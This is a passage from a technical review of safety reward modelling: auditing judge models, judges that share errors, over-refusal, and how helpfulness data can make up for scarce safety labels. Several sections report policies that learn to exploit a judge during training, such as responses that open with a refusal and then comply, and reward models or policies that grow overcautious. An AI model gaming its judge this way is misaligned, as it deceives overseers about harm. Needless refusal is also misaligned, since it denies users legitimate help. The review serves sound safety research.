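Checking machine labels costs more than producing them. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports that its author checked 50 of 12,658 machine verdicts and agreed with 48. That is 96% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Checking 500 would narrow the interval to about 2 percentage points either way. If two people each check 500 comparisons at $6 per comparison, the audit costs $6,000, ten times as much as the labels at the 2023 price. Together, the labels and the audit cost $6,600, which is still 11% of the cost of having people label everything.

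When the judge supplies the reward directly, it uses compute in every training run. Labelling the 10,000 comparisons once with a 70B judge takes about 4 GPU-hours, while answering one yes-or-no question about all 500,000 responses takes 49. OpenAI's method uses about 15 questions for a request that the policy should refuse. If the judge has to process the response again for each question, 15 questions about the 100,000 responses to safety-related prompts take 146 GPU-hours, which adds a third to the compute for the run. Judges that write assessments take even longer.

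At $2 per GPU-hour, those 146 GPU-hours cost $292, which is small next to the cost of human labels. Compute costs matter more to a developer who plans dozens of runs under the same rules. That developer would save money by training an 8B safety model on the judge's labels, because the 8B model scores all 500,000 responses in under 6 GPU-hours.

A judge in the training loop also has to stay available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separately served judge that can veto responses that have passed automated checks. With its strict setting on, a response fails if the judge can't be reached after several tries, so an outage can't lead to an unreviewed response being rewarded.

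### Errors that judges share

A second judge is a cheap way to check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. On one human-labelled test set, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. It would have missed about 3 if the two judges' errors were independent.

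The overlap remained after reinforcement learning. In an audit of two runs, human annotators found 10 harmful responses among those that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. Ten responses are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the result is evidence against relying on one model to audit another.

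Agreement between judges can therefore look more reassuring than it should. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, used a model from another family to recheck its harmfulness verdicts on 300 requests. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of verdicts was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the verdicts don't depend on one company's model, but both models could still miss the same harm.

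A judge and a policy may also share gaps in knowledge, especially if they come from the same pretrained model. These experiments don't measure that overlap, but they show how training can exploit a judge's errors. Lee and colleagues tracked the share of responses to harmful prompts that Jev confidently rated safe but another classifier rated harmful. When the reward was Jev's probability that the response was safe, this share fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run on an 8B Llama model. When the reward was that probability rounded to 0 or 1, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs.

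Rounding also removes most of the learning signal. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt. With rounded rewards, all eight received the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75% when the reward was a probability. Successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, still fell with rounded rewards, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

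When WildGuard, an open classifier, was the judge, many of the suspect responses opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. By one auditing model's labels, the share of harmful responses WildGuard confidently passed doubled in one of two runs. A second auditing model flagged only 18 of the 310 late responses behind that increase. People did not check these responses, so it isn't certain which auditing model was right.

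Human audits can also correct false alarms. Among responses that Jev confidently passed but the auditing classifier flagged as unsafe or controversial, people judged only 13.3% harmful. An audit should therefore include responses on which models disagree and a random sample of those that every model labels safe. These responses should come from late in training, when the policy has had time to adapt to the judge.

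### Over-refusal and unclear rules

A judge model that scores only harm favours needless refusals, as does a reward model trained only on harmlessness. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) therefore gives GPT-4o different instructions for harmful and harmless requests, so that refusing a harmless one lowers the reward. This requires sorting the prompts correctly beforehand. *RM-OPD* (2026) covers both harm and needless refusal in one rubric, which states that refusing is "not automatically safer" but also that specific details can themselves be the harm.

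Lee and colleagues rewarded the policy for answering harmless requests helpfully, but over-refusal still varied widely between runs. The Llama policy refused 29% of a difficult set of harmless prompts before training, 43% after one run, and 23% after another that differed only in its random seed. A 7B Qwen policy went from 18% to 70% in one run and to 27% in the other. On XSTest, an easier set, the Llama policy's refusals hardly changed. Testing only easy prompts, or only one run, could therefore miss the over-refusal.

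Developers sometimes need to correct the criteria used to label responses. When OpenAI's annotators ranked responses about self-harm, some favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people in other countries. Correcting this can mean collecting the human labels again. If a judge model applies written rules, the developer can instead add a question about whether the hotline serves the user's country and rerun the model.

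An audit can show where rules are unclear if two people label each response independently. In the audit of Jev, the two annotators had shared guidelines, but their kappa was only 0.21, and they never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. More labels under the same guidelines wouldn't settle such cases. The developer has to decide what the rule should be, add the disputed responses to the guidelines as examples, and have both people label a new sample.

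## When helpfulness data can make up for scarce safety data

Careful human safety labels are likely to stay scarce, even when a model supplies most of the safety labels. A large helpfulness dataset can help a reward model learn more from a small safety dataset, because judging either quality requires much of the same information about prompts and responses.

### Shared features, different weights

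Suppose a user asks for a forged prescription, and one response writes it while the other declines. To judge either helpfulness or safety, a reward model has to detect what the user asked for, whether each response does it, and whether either response is a refusal. But compliance here raises the helpfulness score and lowers the safety score.

The backbone turns facts about a response, such as whether it is a refusal, into numbers called features. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Learning the features can take a lot of data, since refusals are worded in many ways and some responses open with a refusal and then comply. Learning the weights takes much less. If the backbone learns to recognise refusals from 100,000 helpfulness comparisons, the 10,000 safety comparisons are needed only to learn how much weight the head should give a refusal.

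To make up for scarce safety data with helpfulness data, a developer can train a single reward model on both, train two heads on one backbone, or train a helpfulness model first and start the safety model from a copy of it.

### How many labels sharing saves

Two groups of researchers worked out the saving in 2020 for a linear model. Each item is a list of d numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. If a learner fits all d weights to n labels, its predictions have an average squared error of order d/n. ("Of order" means that the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms.)

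Now suppose that several tasks rely on the same r features, where each feature is a weighted sum of the d inputs and r is much smaller than d. The weights for a task then have the form

$$w = B\alpha$$

where the d × r matrix B holds the shared features and α holds the task's own r weights. The learner first estimates B from N labels on other tasks. It then freezes B and fits only α to the n labels on the scarce task. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, proved that the error is then at most of order

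$$\frac{dr^2}{N} + \frac{r}{n}$$

The first term is the error from imperfect features, which falls as the other tasks supply more labels. The second is the error from fitting r weights instead of d.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu et al., 2020) gives a bound of dr/N + r/n for the average over many possible tasks with scarce data. For any one fixed task, the bound also contains r². Safety is one fixed task, so the bound with r² is the more cautious guide.

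The table uses d = 100, r = 5 and N = 100,000, with every constant factor equal to 1. It shows how the terms scale but doesn't predict the error of a real reward model.

| Safety labels (n) | Safety data alone | Shared features, cautious version | Shared features, average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0055 |

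With 1,000 safety labels, sharing cuts the error to between a tenth and a third of what it would be without sharing. With 10,000, as in the running example, sharing helps only in the less cautious version. Changing d would barely affect this, because d multiplies both the error without sharing and the error from estimating the shared features. The ratio of N to n matters more, and for sharing to help it has to exceed about r² in the cautious version and about r in the other. Ten helpfulness labels per safety label is therefore enough for about three shared features in the cautious version and about ten in the other.

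The error from imperfect features doesn't shrink as safety labels accumulate. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that this error can outweigh the benefit of sharing, and they link it to the negative transfer seen in large neural networks. In the cautious version above, training the backbone on the safety labels becomes better than freezing it at about 3,800 labels. A developer who keeps the backbone frozen while adding safety labels should therefore check periodically whether training it would now work better.

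### Versions for comparisons and pointwise labels

Comparisons follow the same scaling. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a Bradley-Terry model with d weights on fixed features and found a bound of order d/n on the squared error. They weight this error by how much the two responses in the training pairs differ on each feature. If both responses comply in nearly every pair, the data contain almost no information about the weight on refusal, and the bound barely limits the error in that weight.

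In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned shared features from all annotators' comparisons and gave each annotator a separate set of r weights on those features. For a new annotator, the learner keeps the features and fits only the new weights. Safety can be treated as the new annotator.

Their bound limits how far the trained policy falls short of a target policy, measured by the new annotator's true preferences. The shortfall is at most of order the square root of the sum of two terms, one for learning the features and one for learning the weights, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as many labels of both kinds. They also proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall below order √(r/n), where r is the number of features and n is the number of safety labels. Even if the model learned the features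 perfectly from helpfulness data, the developer would still need safety labels in proportion to the number of features.

For pointwise labels, *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (2022) gives a similar result for yes-or-no tasks. Roughly, each task needs only as many labels as it would if the shared features were already known, provided the tasks together have enough labels to identify those features.

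These results assume that every task uses exactly the same features. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for LoRA adapters. Its method shares one of an adapter's two thin matrices among all annotators and fits the other separately for each. Its guarantee includes an extra error term that depends on how diverse the annotators' preferences are. A developer could build helpfulness and safety adapters in the same way. For a square weight matrix, the safety data would then have to fit only half of the adapter's weights.

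### Whether helpfulness data are varied enough

The saving depends on the other tasks being varied enough to use every shared feature. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which no other task gives any weight to one of the r features. The labels from those tasks then contain no information about that feature, so adding more of them doesn't help. Du and colleagues' linear theorem requires at least 2r other tasks, with weights that cover all the features fairly evenly.

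Treated as one task with one set of weights, helpfulness would give the linear learner only one feature, the helpfulness score. But annotators value different things in different kinds of response, such as correctness in an answer to a maths problem and tone in a letter of condolence. A helpfulness dataset that covers many kinds of request therefore behaves more like many tasks. Separate labels for qualities such as accuracy and length would add more variety.

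Some features matter almost exclusively for safety, such as whether a stated quantity turns general chemistry into usable instructions for a weapon. An annotator choosing between two pasta recipes never has to consider this. A reward model also can't learn much about refusals from helpfulness data that contains hardly any.

Du and colleagues quantify this kind of gap with a number c, which measures how well the inputs of the other tasks cover those of the scarce task. In their theorem, the part of the error bound that comes from learning features is proportional to 1/c. If some feature of harmful requests has only a tenth as much variance in the helpfulness data as in the safety data, c is at most 0.1, and the guarantee is no better than if the developer had 10,000 helpfulness comparisons instead of 100,000.

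Ordinary helpfulness data can probably teach a reward model general features, such as whether a response answers the question, but not specialised knowledge of harm. Having annotators also judge which response in each safety pair is more helpful would narrow this gap at little extra cost. The developer could then spend more of the safety budget on technical and borderline cases, where transfer from helpfulness data is least likely.

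### Sharing weights compared with sharing features

A small example shows that helpfulness and safety can conflict and still share features. It has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, and label noise with variance 1. Helpfulness and safety each have a weight vector of length 1. Their similarity ρ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The developer has enough helpfulness data to know the helpfulness weights exactly.

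The developer could fit the safety weights to n safety labels by least squares, with an expected squared error of d/(n − d − 1). The alternative is to use the helpfulness weights for safety too. The error is then the squared distance between the two vectors, which is 2(1 − ρ), so borrowing the weights helps only if

$$2(1-\rho) < \frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

With 200 safety labels, the right-hand side is about 1.01, and borrowing helpfulness data helps if ρ is above about 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.94 with 1,000 labels and 0.995 with 10,000. A rough match is therefore good enough when safety labels are very scarce, but once there are thousands, borrowing does more harm than good even if the mismatch is small.

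*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports evidence from real preferences that fits the low end of this range. Its model combines a set of weights shared by all users with a personal adjustment for each user. For new users, adding the personal adjustment never improved on the shared weights alone. With five comparisons per user, the adjustment fitted noise and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. However, people's general preferences are probably much more alike than helpfulness and safety are on harmful requests.

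Now let ρ = −1, so that anything that makes a response more helpful also makes it less safe. Reusing the helpfulness weights for safety gives an error of 4, worse than the error of 1 from scoring every response zero. But the correct safety score is just the helpfulness score with its sign reversed, and ten safety labels are enough to get the sign right about 99.5% of the time.

The next table compares three ways of using helpfulness data when there are 1,000 safety labels. Fitting all 100 safety weights from scratch would give an error of 0.11.

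| Similarity ρ | Use the helpfulness weights | Multiply the helpfulness score by the best constant | Fit two weights on features that cover both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.002 |

The last column assumes that the developer has the right two features, for example from a backbone trained on varied data. The error then doesn't depend on how much the tasks conflict. If the helpfulness score is the only feature, the worst case is ρ = 0, because the score contains no information about safety. Conflict between the objectives is therefore a much stronger argument against sharing a score than against sharing a backbone.

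Some theoretical results on joint training require the objectives to agree. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train two heads on one backbone, one on plentiful comparisons and the other on scarcer scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They prove that joint training eventually lowers the error of both heads, and that a high score from the first head guarantees a minimum average score from the second. Both proofs assume that the two kinds of label are positively correlated overall. This is reasonable for those attributes, but it could fail if the comparisons favour compliance with harmful requests and the scores penalise it. The guarantees would then no longer apply, though the heads could still share useful features.

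### When a single score can still work

A mixed reward model can reward compliance with harmless requests and penalise compliance with harmful ones if it distinguishes between the two. Its backbone can represent the two kinds of compliance as separate features, and its head can give the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. The Bradley-Terry loss permits this because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

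Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a prompt's topic affects the comparison between responses only by changing how much their features count, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, people may want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

The network needs enough capacity to compute these combinations. In the example with ρ = −1, a linear model with one set of 100 weights can't compute them. If it is trained on ten times as many helpfulness labels as safety labels, its weights end up near 9/11 of the helpfulness weights, because the larger dataset has more influence on the fit. The squared error is then 0.03 on helpfulness and 3.3 on safety.

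A second set of 100 weights that applies only to harmful prompts would remove the conflict. But each dataset would then fit its own weights, and nothing learned from one would transfer to the other. A deep network can avoid both problems by sharing features in its lower layers and combining them differently for each kind of prompt in its upper layers. A small network may not have enough capacity to do this.

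The labels also have to be consistent for each kind of prompt. If annotators compare the same pairs for both helpfulness and safety, as they did for BeaverTails, the two labels can conflict, and the input to a mixed model doesn't show which question each label answers. If a pair has equal numbers of opposing labels, the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score, so the developer has to merge the labels with a rule before training. This problem is less common when helpfulness and safety have separate prompts, as in Anthropic's collections, because the prompt usually shows which question the annotator answered.

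However, if the helpfulness and safety data use separate prompts, and annotators prefer refusals mainly on prompts with alarming wording, the reward model may learn to respond to the wording instead of the harm. It could then score a refusal above a helpful answer when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a related problem in reward models that score either helpfulness or harmlessness on request. They added synthetic labels to Anthropic's data so that each kind of prompt could appear with either objective. When the kind of prompt always matched the objective during training, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data helped. Separate heads did better than one head with the objective stated in the input, and training the backbone to discard clues about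 the objective improved accuracy further.

Weaker correlations can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, they trained reward models on preferences that depended on truthfulness and instruction-following, then tested them on pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so the problem would have been largely hidden in an ordinary held-out test. A developer with a mixed reward model should therefore test it on harmless requests with alarming wording and on harmful requests phrased politely, as well as on ordinary held-out data.

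### What the linear model leaves out

Nobody knows how many features helpfulness and safety share, so a developer can't put a real value of r into the formulas. The backbone has also already learned many features from pretraining. A small safety set may therefore work better than the formulas suggest. But helpfulness data may add less, because a separate safety model that starts from the same checkpoint has those features too.

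Du and colleagues extend their result to more general features and to simple two-layer neural networks. Those versions assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, which isn't true when one dataset contains ordinary requests and the other contains attacks.

The linear theorems also treat learning the features separately from using them. If a developer trains the whole backbone on both datasets, the two tasks can interfere, and the result can depend on the learning rate, the order of training and the proportions of the data. None of these factors appear in the formulas.

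Finally, a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the estimated weights converge to the correct ones by their measure, yet a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the policy can pick a response that the training data barely cover and whose score is too high by chance. A safety head that is accurate on average could similarly overrate a rare kind of harmful response, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy to produce it more often.

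## What experiments on mixed training found

Experiments on mixed training give more direct evidence than the formulas for shared features, which can't predict whether 100,000 helpfulness comparisons will make a real reward model better or worse at judging safety. Some of these experiments replace safety data with helpfulness data, while others add helpfulness data to the safety data. Only the second kind matches the situation of a developer who already has both sets.

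### Replacing safety data with helpfulness data

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of Anthropic's data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, the size of the harmlessness set. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

Models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did far worse than chance on the other quality. A model whose scores were unrelated to harm would rank about half of the harmlessness pairs correctly. A model can fall well below half only if its scores track something relevant, such as whether a response complies, in the wrong direction.

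Mixed models could do well on both qualities, and the proportions mattered much less for larger models. In these models, average accuracy over the two qualities rose steeply once the mixture contained some data for each, then stayed fairly flat. Smaller models had a more distinct peak near an even mix. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may in effect classify the prompt, then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this more reliably.

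The mixture closest to the running example had 90% helpfulness data. It included 4,200 safety comparisons, while the even mixture included 21,000 safety comparisons. Moving from the even mixture to the 90% one adds 16,800 helpfulness comparisons and removes as many safety comparisons, so the results don't show the effect of either change alone. A developer with 10,000 safety comparisons can keep all of them when adding the helpfulness data.

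In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the weight on the harmlessness loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. If each loss is a sum over comparisons, λ = 10 would give the two datasets in the running example equal total weight. Anthropic's datasets were closer in size, so the same λ shifted training much further towards safety in its experiments. Correcting for the imbalance in this way would probably reduce a large reward model's helpfulness accuracy only slightly.

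The interference seems to come from conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than from mixing tasks in general. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large models did as well on each kind of task as models trained on that kind alone.

Mixed training also has effects that accuracy doesn't measure. Models trained only on helpfulness gave well-calibrated probabilities, while mixed models were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with their rankings a little more often than the scores implied. When Bai and colleagues trained a 52B policy against a 52B mixed reward model, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. A developer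 with separate helpfulness and safety scores could have reduced the weight on safety partway through the run.

### Recognising harmful prompts from ten examples

If a mixed model does work by classifying prompts first, one thing it must learn from the safety data is which prompts are harmful. Bai and colleagues found that this takes very few labels. They built a detector from the features that a language model computes for a prompt, and measured how far those features lie from the average helpfulness prompt:

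$$\text{distance} = (v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)$$

Here v is the prompt's feature vector, μ is the average vector for helpfulness prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those prompts' vectors. A deviation from μ adds more to the distance in directions where helpfulness prompts vary little. The final version subtracts the same distance computed without the correlations between features.

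The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model supplying the features | Harmful examples used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 52B | 0 | about 0.85 |
| 52B | 10 | 0.94 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 |

Ten examples did about as much for the smallest model as making it 4,000 times larger.

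This is encouraging for a developer with few safety labels, but the test was fairly easy. Workers produced the two sets of prompts in separate tasks, so the detector could have used differences in style as well as harm. The hard cases are harmless requests with alarming wording and harmful requests phrased like ordinary ones. A detector also classifies only the prompt, so the reward model still has to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

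### Two models that share some data

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety but gave each some of the other's data. They chose the mixtures after extensive experiments.

| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | An equal amount, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets |
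| Safety | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public datasets, making up 10% of the mixture |

They then tested each model on both qualities.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

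The helpfulness model nearly matched the safety model on Meta's safety test, while the safety model did much worse on helpfulness. Differences in their training mixtures could explain much of this asymmetry. The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, and up to half of its mixture came from other sources, compared with a tenth for the safety model. The results therefore don't establish that helpfulness data transfers better to safety than safety data does to helpfulness.

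Part of the safety model's lead also came from a term Meta added to its loss function, which trains the model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Without that term, the model's accuracy on the safety test was 63.7%, less than one point above the helpfulness model's. The term had a much larger effect on how well a score cutoff catches unsafe responses, raising the share that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

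The gap between the two models was larger on the clearest cases than on average. Among safety pairs where annotators had marked one response as significantly better, the safety model ranked 94.3% correctly and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the helpfulness model made almost twice as many mistakes. On pairs that annotators could barely tell apart, the two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other and close to chance.

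Touvron and colleagues report that mixing in 10% helpfulness data especially helped the safety model on pairs in which both responses were safe, but they don't give the size of the gain. These pairs made up 47% of the safety data, and even the final model ranked only 56.9% of them correctly. The helpfulness data probably helped because annotators who saw two safe responses chose the more useful one. Learning to predict those choices would improve the model's accuracy without making it better at detecting harm.

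In the running example, Meta's recipe would use very little of the developer's helpfulness data. Making helpfulness data 10% of the training mix would add about 1,100 helpfulness comparisons to the 10,000 safety comparisons and leave out the other 98,900. This addition is sensible and takes little extra compute, but it doesn't test whether a much larger helpfulness set could make up for scarce safety labels.

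Meta said it used two models because a single one would have to both rank responses and distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data. The helpfulness model comes closest to that, and its results suggest that a large mixed model would lose only a little average accuracy.

### Adding helpfulness data to a fixed safety set

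Tanwar and Atanasova ran an experiment closer to the developer's decision. They took six small pretrained networks, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. From each they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model, with three random seeds for each, which gave 54 reward models. The mixed models trained on all of Anthropic's public comparisons, so they had the same safety data as the harmlessness models plus nearly three times as much helpfulness data.

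The table shows how often each kind of model ranked the correct response first, averaged over sizes and seeds. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test prompts | Correct response | Harmlessness data only | Helpfulness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful | Refusal | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| XSTest, harmless but alarming | Answer | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99% | 19% | 87% |
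| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 96% | 0% | 42% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 89% | 11% | 31% |

On XSTest, only the mixed model did better than chance on both harmful and harmless prompts. It averaged 75% over the two, compared with 52% for the harmlessness model and 51% for the helpfulness model. Those two models each scored near-perfectly on one type of prompt because they almost always favoured refusals or almost always favoured answers. The mixed model scored lower than the harmlessness model on harmful prompts (86% against 99%) but much higher on harmless ones (64% against 6%), which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

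The results on dangerous requests are much worse. The mixed models scored the compliant response above the refusal more than half the time, even though they had trained on all the safety comparisons used for the harmlessness models. Perhaps offensive requests are easy to recognise from their wording, while dangerous ones often look like ordinary requests for instructions, and most of the training data rewarded following instructions.

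Mixing the data hurt helpfulness much less than safety. Across 17 tests of helpfulness, adding the safety data lowered average accuracy only from 51.3% to 50.3%. Where the two datasets conflicted, the reward model seems to have mostly fit the larger one. In the running example, helpfulness comparisons outnumber safety comparisons by ten to one instead of about three to one, so a developer who simply pooled them should expect a larger drop in safety accuracy unless the safety loss gets a higher weight.

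Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of items ranked correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also ranked correctly. Retention averaged 0.62 on safety tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests, and ranged from 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions to 0.24 on some adversarial ones. This is a demanding standard because one specialist is right about nearly every prompt that calls for a refusal and the other about nearly every prompt that calls for an answer. The mixed model is therefore being compared with a hypothetical judge that always picks the right specialist.

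Harmlessness models did best on several tests in which the wrong response is polished but fails to follow the instruction, which looks like transfer from safety data to helpfulness. On one of these tests they scored 74%, while the helpfulness models scored 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust. But the harmlessness models ranked only 16% of an ordinary set of instruction-following pairs correctly, compared with 96% for the helpfulness models. They may just give low scores to whatever the helpfulness models score highly, which would raise their accuracy when a test's wrong answers are designed to look helpful. Either way, the mixed models didn't keep the advantage, scoring 21% on the test where the harmlessness models scored 74%.

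### Model size and the age of the data

The problem is worse in small networks. The table lists the mixed SmolLM2 models by increasing size. The second column compares each mixed model's accuracy on held-out data for both qualities with the specialists' accuracy on their own data.

| Size of mixed model | Accuracy lost by mixing | Dangerous requests | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
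| 135 million | about 6 points | 15% | 70% | 66% |
| 360 million | about 4 points | 36% | 90% | 67% |
| 1.7 billion | about 1 point | 69% | 98% | 68% |

This agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger models are less sensitive to the mixture. But the three GPT-2 models showed no steady improvement with size, although the results for the largest one varied a lot between seeds. On dangerous requests, the 1.7B mixed model still scored 31 points below its harmlessness-only counterpart, which scored almost 100%. Testing would be needed to show whether that gap closes at 70B.

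The data may matter as much as size. In Anthropic's 2022 safety comparisons, a flat refusal was usually enough to win, so the harmlessness models got little training in when an answer is acceptable. Including harmless requests with alarming wording in the safety set, and labelling answers to them as better than refusals, would probably reduce the conflict with helpfulness data.

### Shared neurons that pull in opposite directions

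Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the networks for the source of the conflict. For each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training data. About half of the neurons selected in either specialist were selected in both, compared with 30% when they picked neurons at random within each layer.

The researchers then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons important to only one specialist lowered it by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of the eightfold difference on safety tests but not all of it.

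A shared neuron could represent a fact used to judge both helpfulness and safety, such as whether the response is a refusal, or it could represent the judgment itself. To find out which, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from one specialist, then from the other. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on safety tests, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much of a conflict.

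On safety, the same neurons raise the score in one specialist and lower it in the other. This is good evidence that the two objectives compete, but weaker evidence that they need separate backbones. Most of the selected neurons were in the last third of the network, close to the head. Each model produces a single score, so somewhere near the end it has to turn "this response complies" into a higher or lower number. Two heads on one backbone could give the same feature opposite weights, but the experiment didn't include that design.

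### Pretraining on forum votes

Instead of mixing plentiful preference data with scarce labels, a developer can train on the plentiful data first and then fine-tune on the scarce labels. Anthropic researchers introduced this in 2021 as preference model pretraining, using votes on online forums, and found that it reduced the number of human labels needed for fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues pretrained their reward models this way, so their results on mixtures already include whatever benefit it brings.

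In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the reply with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models on these pairs, then fine-tuned the 7B and 72B versions on three preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. They compared the results with models that had the same fine-tuning but no Stack Exchange training.

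In a preliminary test with 800,000 preference pairs based on forum votes, a model trained only on the mathematics forum scored 83.3% on RewardBench, a broad test of reward models, while one trained on a sample from all the forums scored 84.4%. The small gap supports the idea that some features of a good response carry over between very different subjects.

The benefit for safety was small. The table gives the average change over four safety tests, in percentage points.

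| Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 samples | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 100,000 samples | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 800,000 samples | +1.5 | −0.4 |

With 7,000 samples, the 7B model improved from 90.7% to 94.5% on the safety part of RewardBench and from 90.5% to 94.0% on harmless prompts that look harmful. The second test has only 157 prompts, so the gain is five or six prompts. Other abilities improved more. For example, the 72B model fine-tuned on the same samples rose from 70.5% to 78.8% on one programming test.

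The smallest dataset is the most relevant to cases where labels are scarce, but its labels are for helpfulness, so the experiment measured how forum votes affect safety judgements when there are few fine-tuning labels of any kind. It doesn't show how a model would perform with 7,000 safety labels.

During forum training, the models' loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, but late in training their loss on harmless requests that look harmful began to rise. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing caution, and suggest that answers to some innocent questions, such as ones about weapons in a game, might also help someone cause real harm. They link this caution to the mixed safety results of the fine-tuned 72B models. Developers who pretrain a model on data without safety labels still have reason to check the model for over-refusal.

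At the speeds assumed for the running example, the forum training on 30 billion tokens would take about 9,000 GPU-hours for a 72B model, compared with 64 GPU-hours to train a 70B reward model on all 110,000 comparisons. For a gain of a point or two on safety, it makes more sense to start from a reward model that somebody else has already pretrained.

### Helpfulness labels that already favour refusal

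The experiments gave sharply different results on what a model learns about harmful requests from helpfulness data. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes harmful prompts, for which the refusal should score higher, and harmless prompts, for which the answer should score higher.

| Model trained only on helpfulness labels | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and Atanasova, Anthropic data, average of six small networks | 8% | 92% |
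| Wang and colleagues, 7,000 samples, 7B model without forum training | 99% | 88% |

The two studies scored the test somewhat differently, but that can't account for a 90-point gap. Model size alone probably doesn't explain it either, since Tanwar and Atanasova's largest helpfulness model did even worse on the harmful prompts, at 5%.

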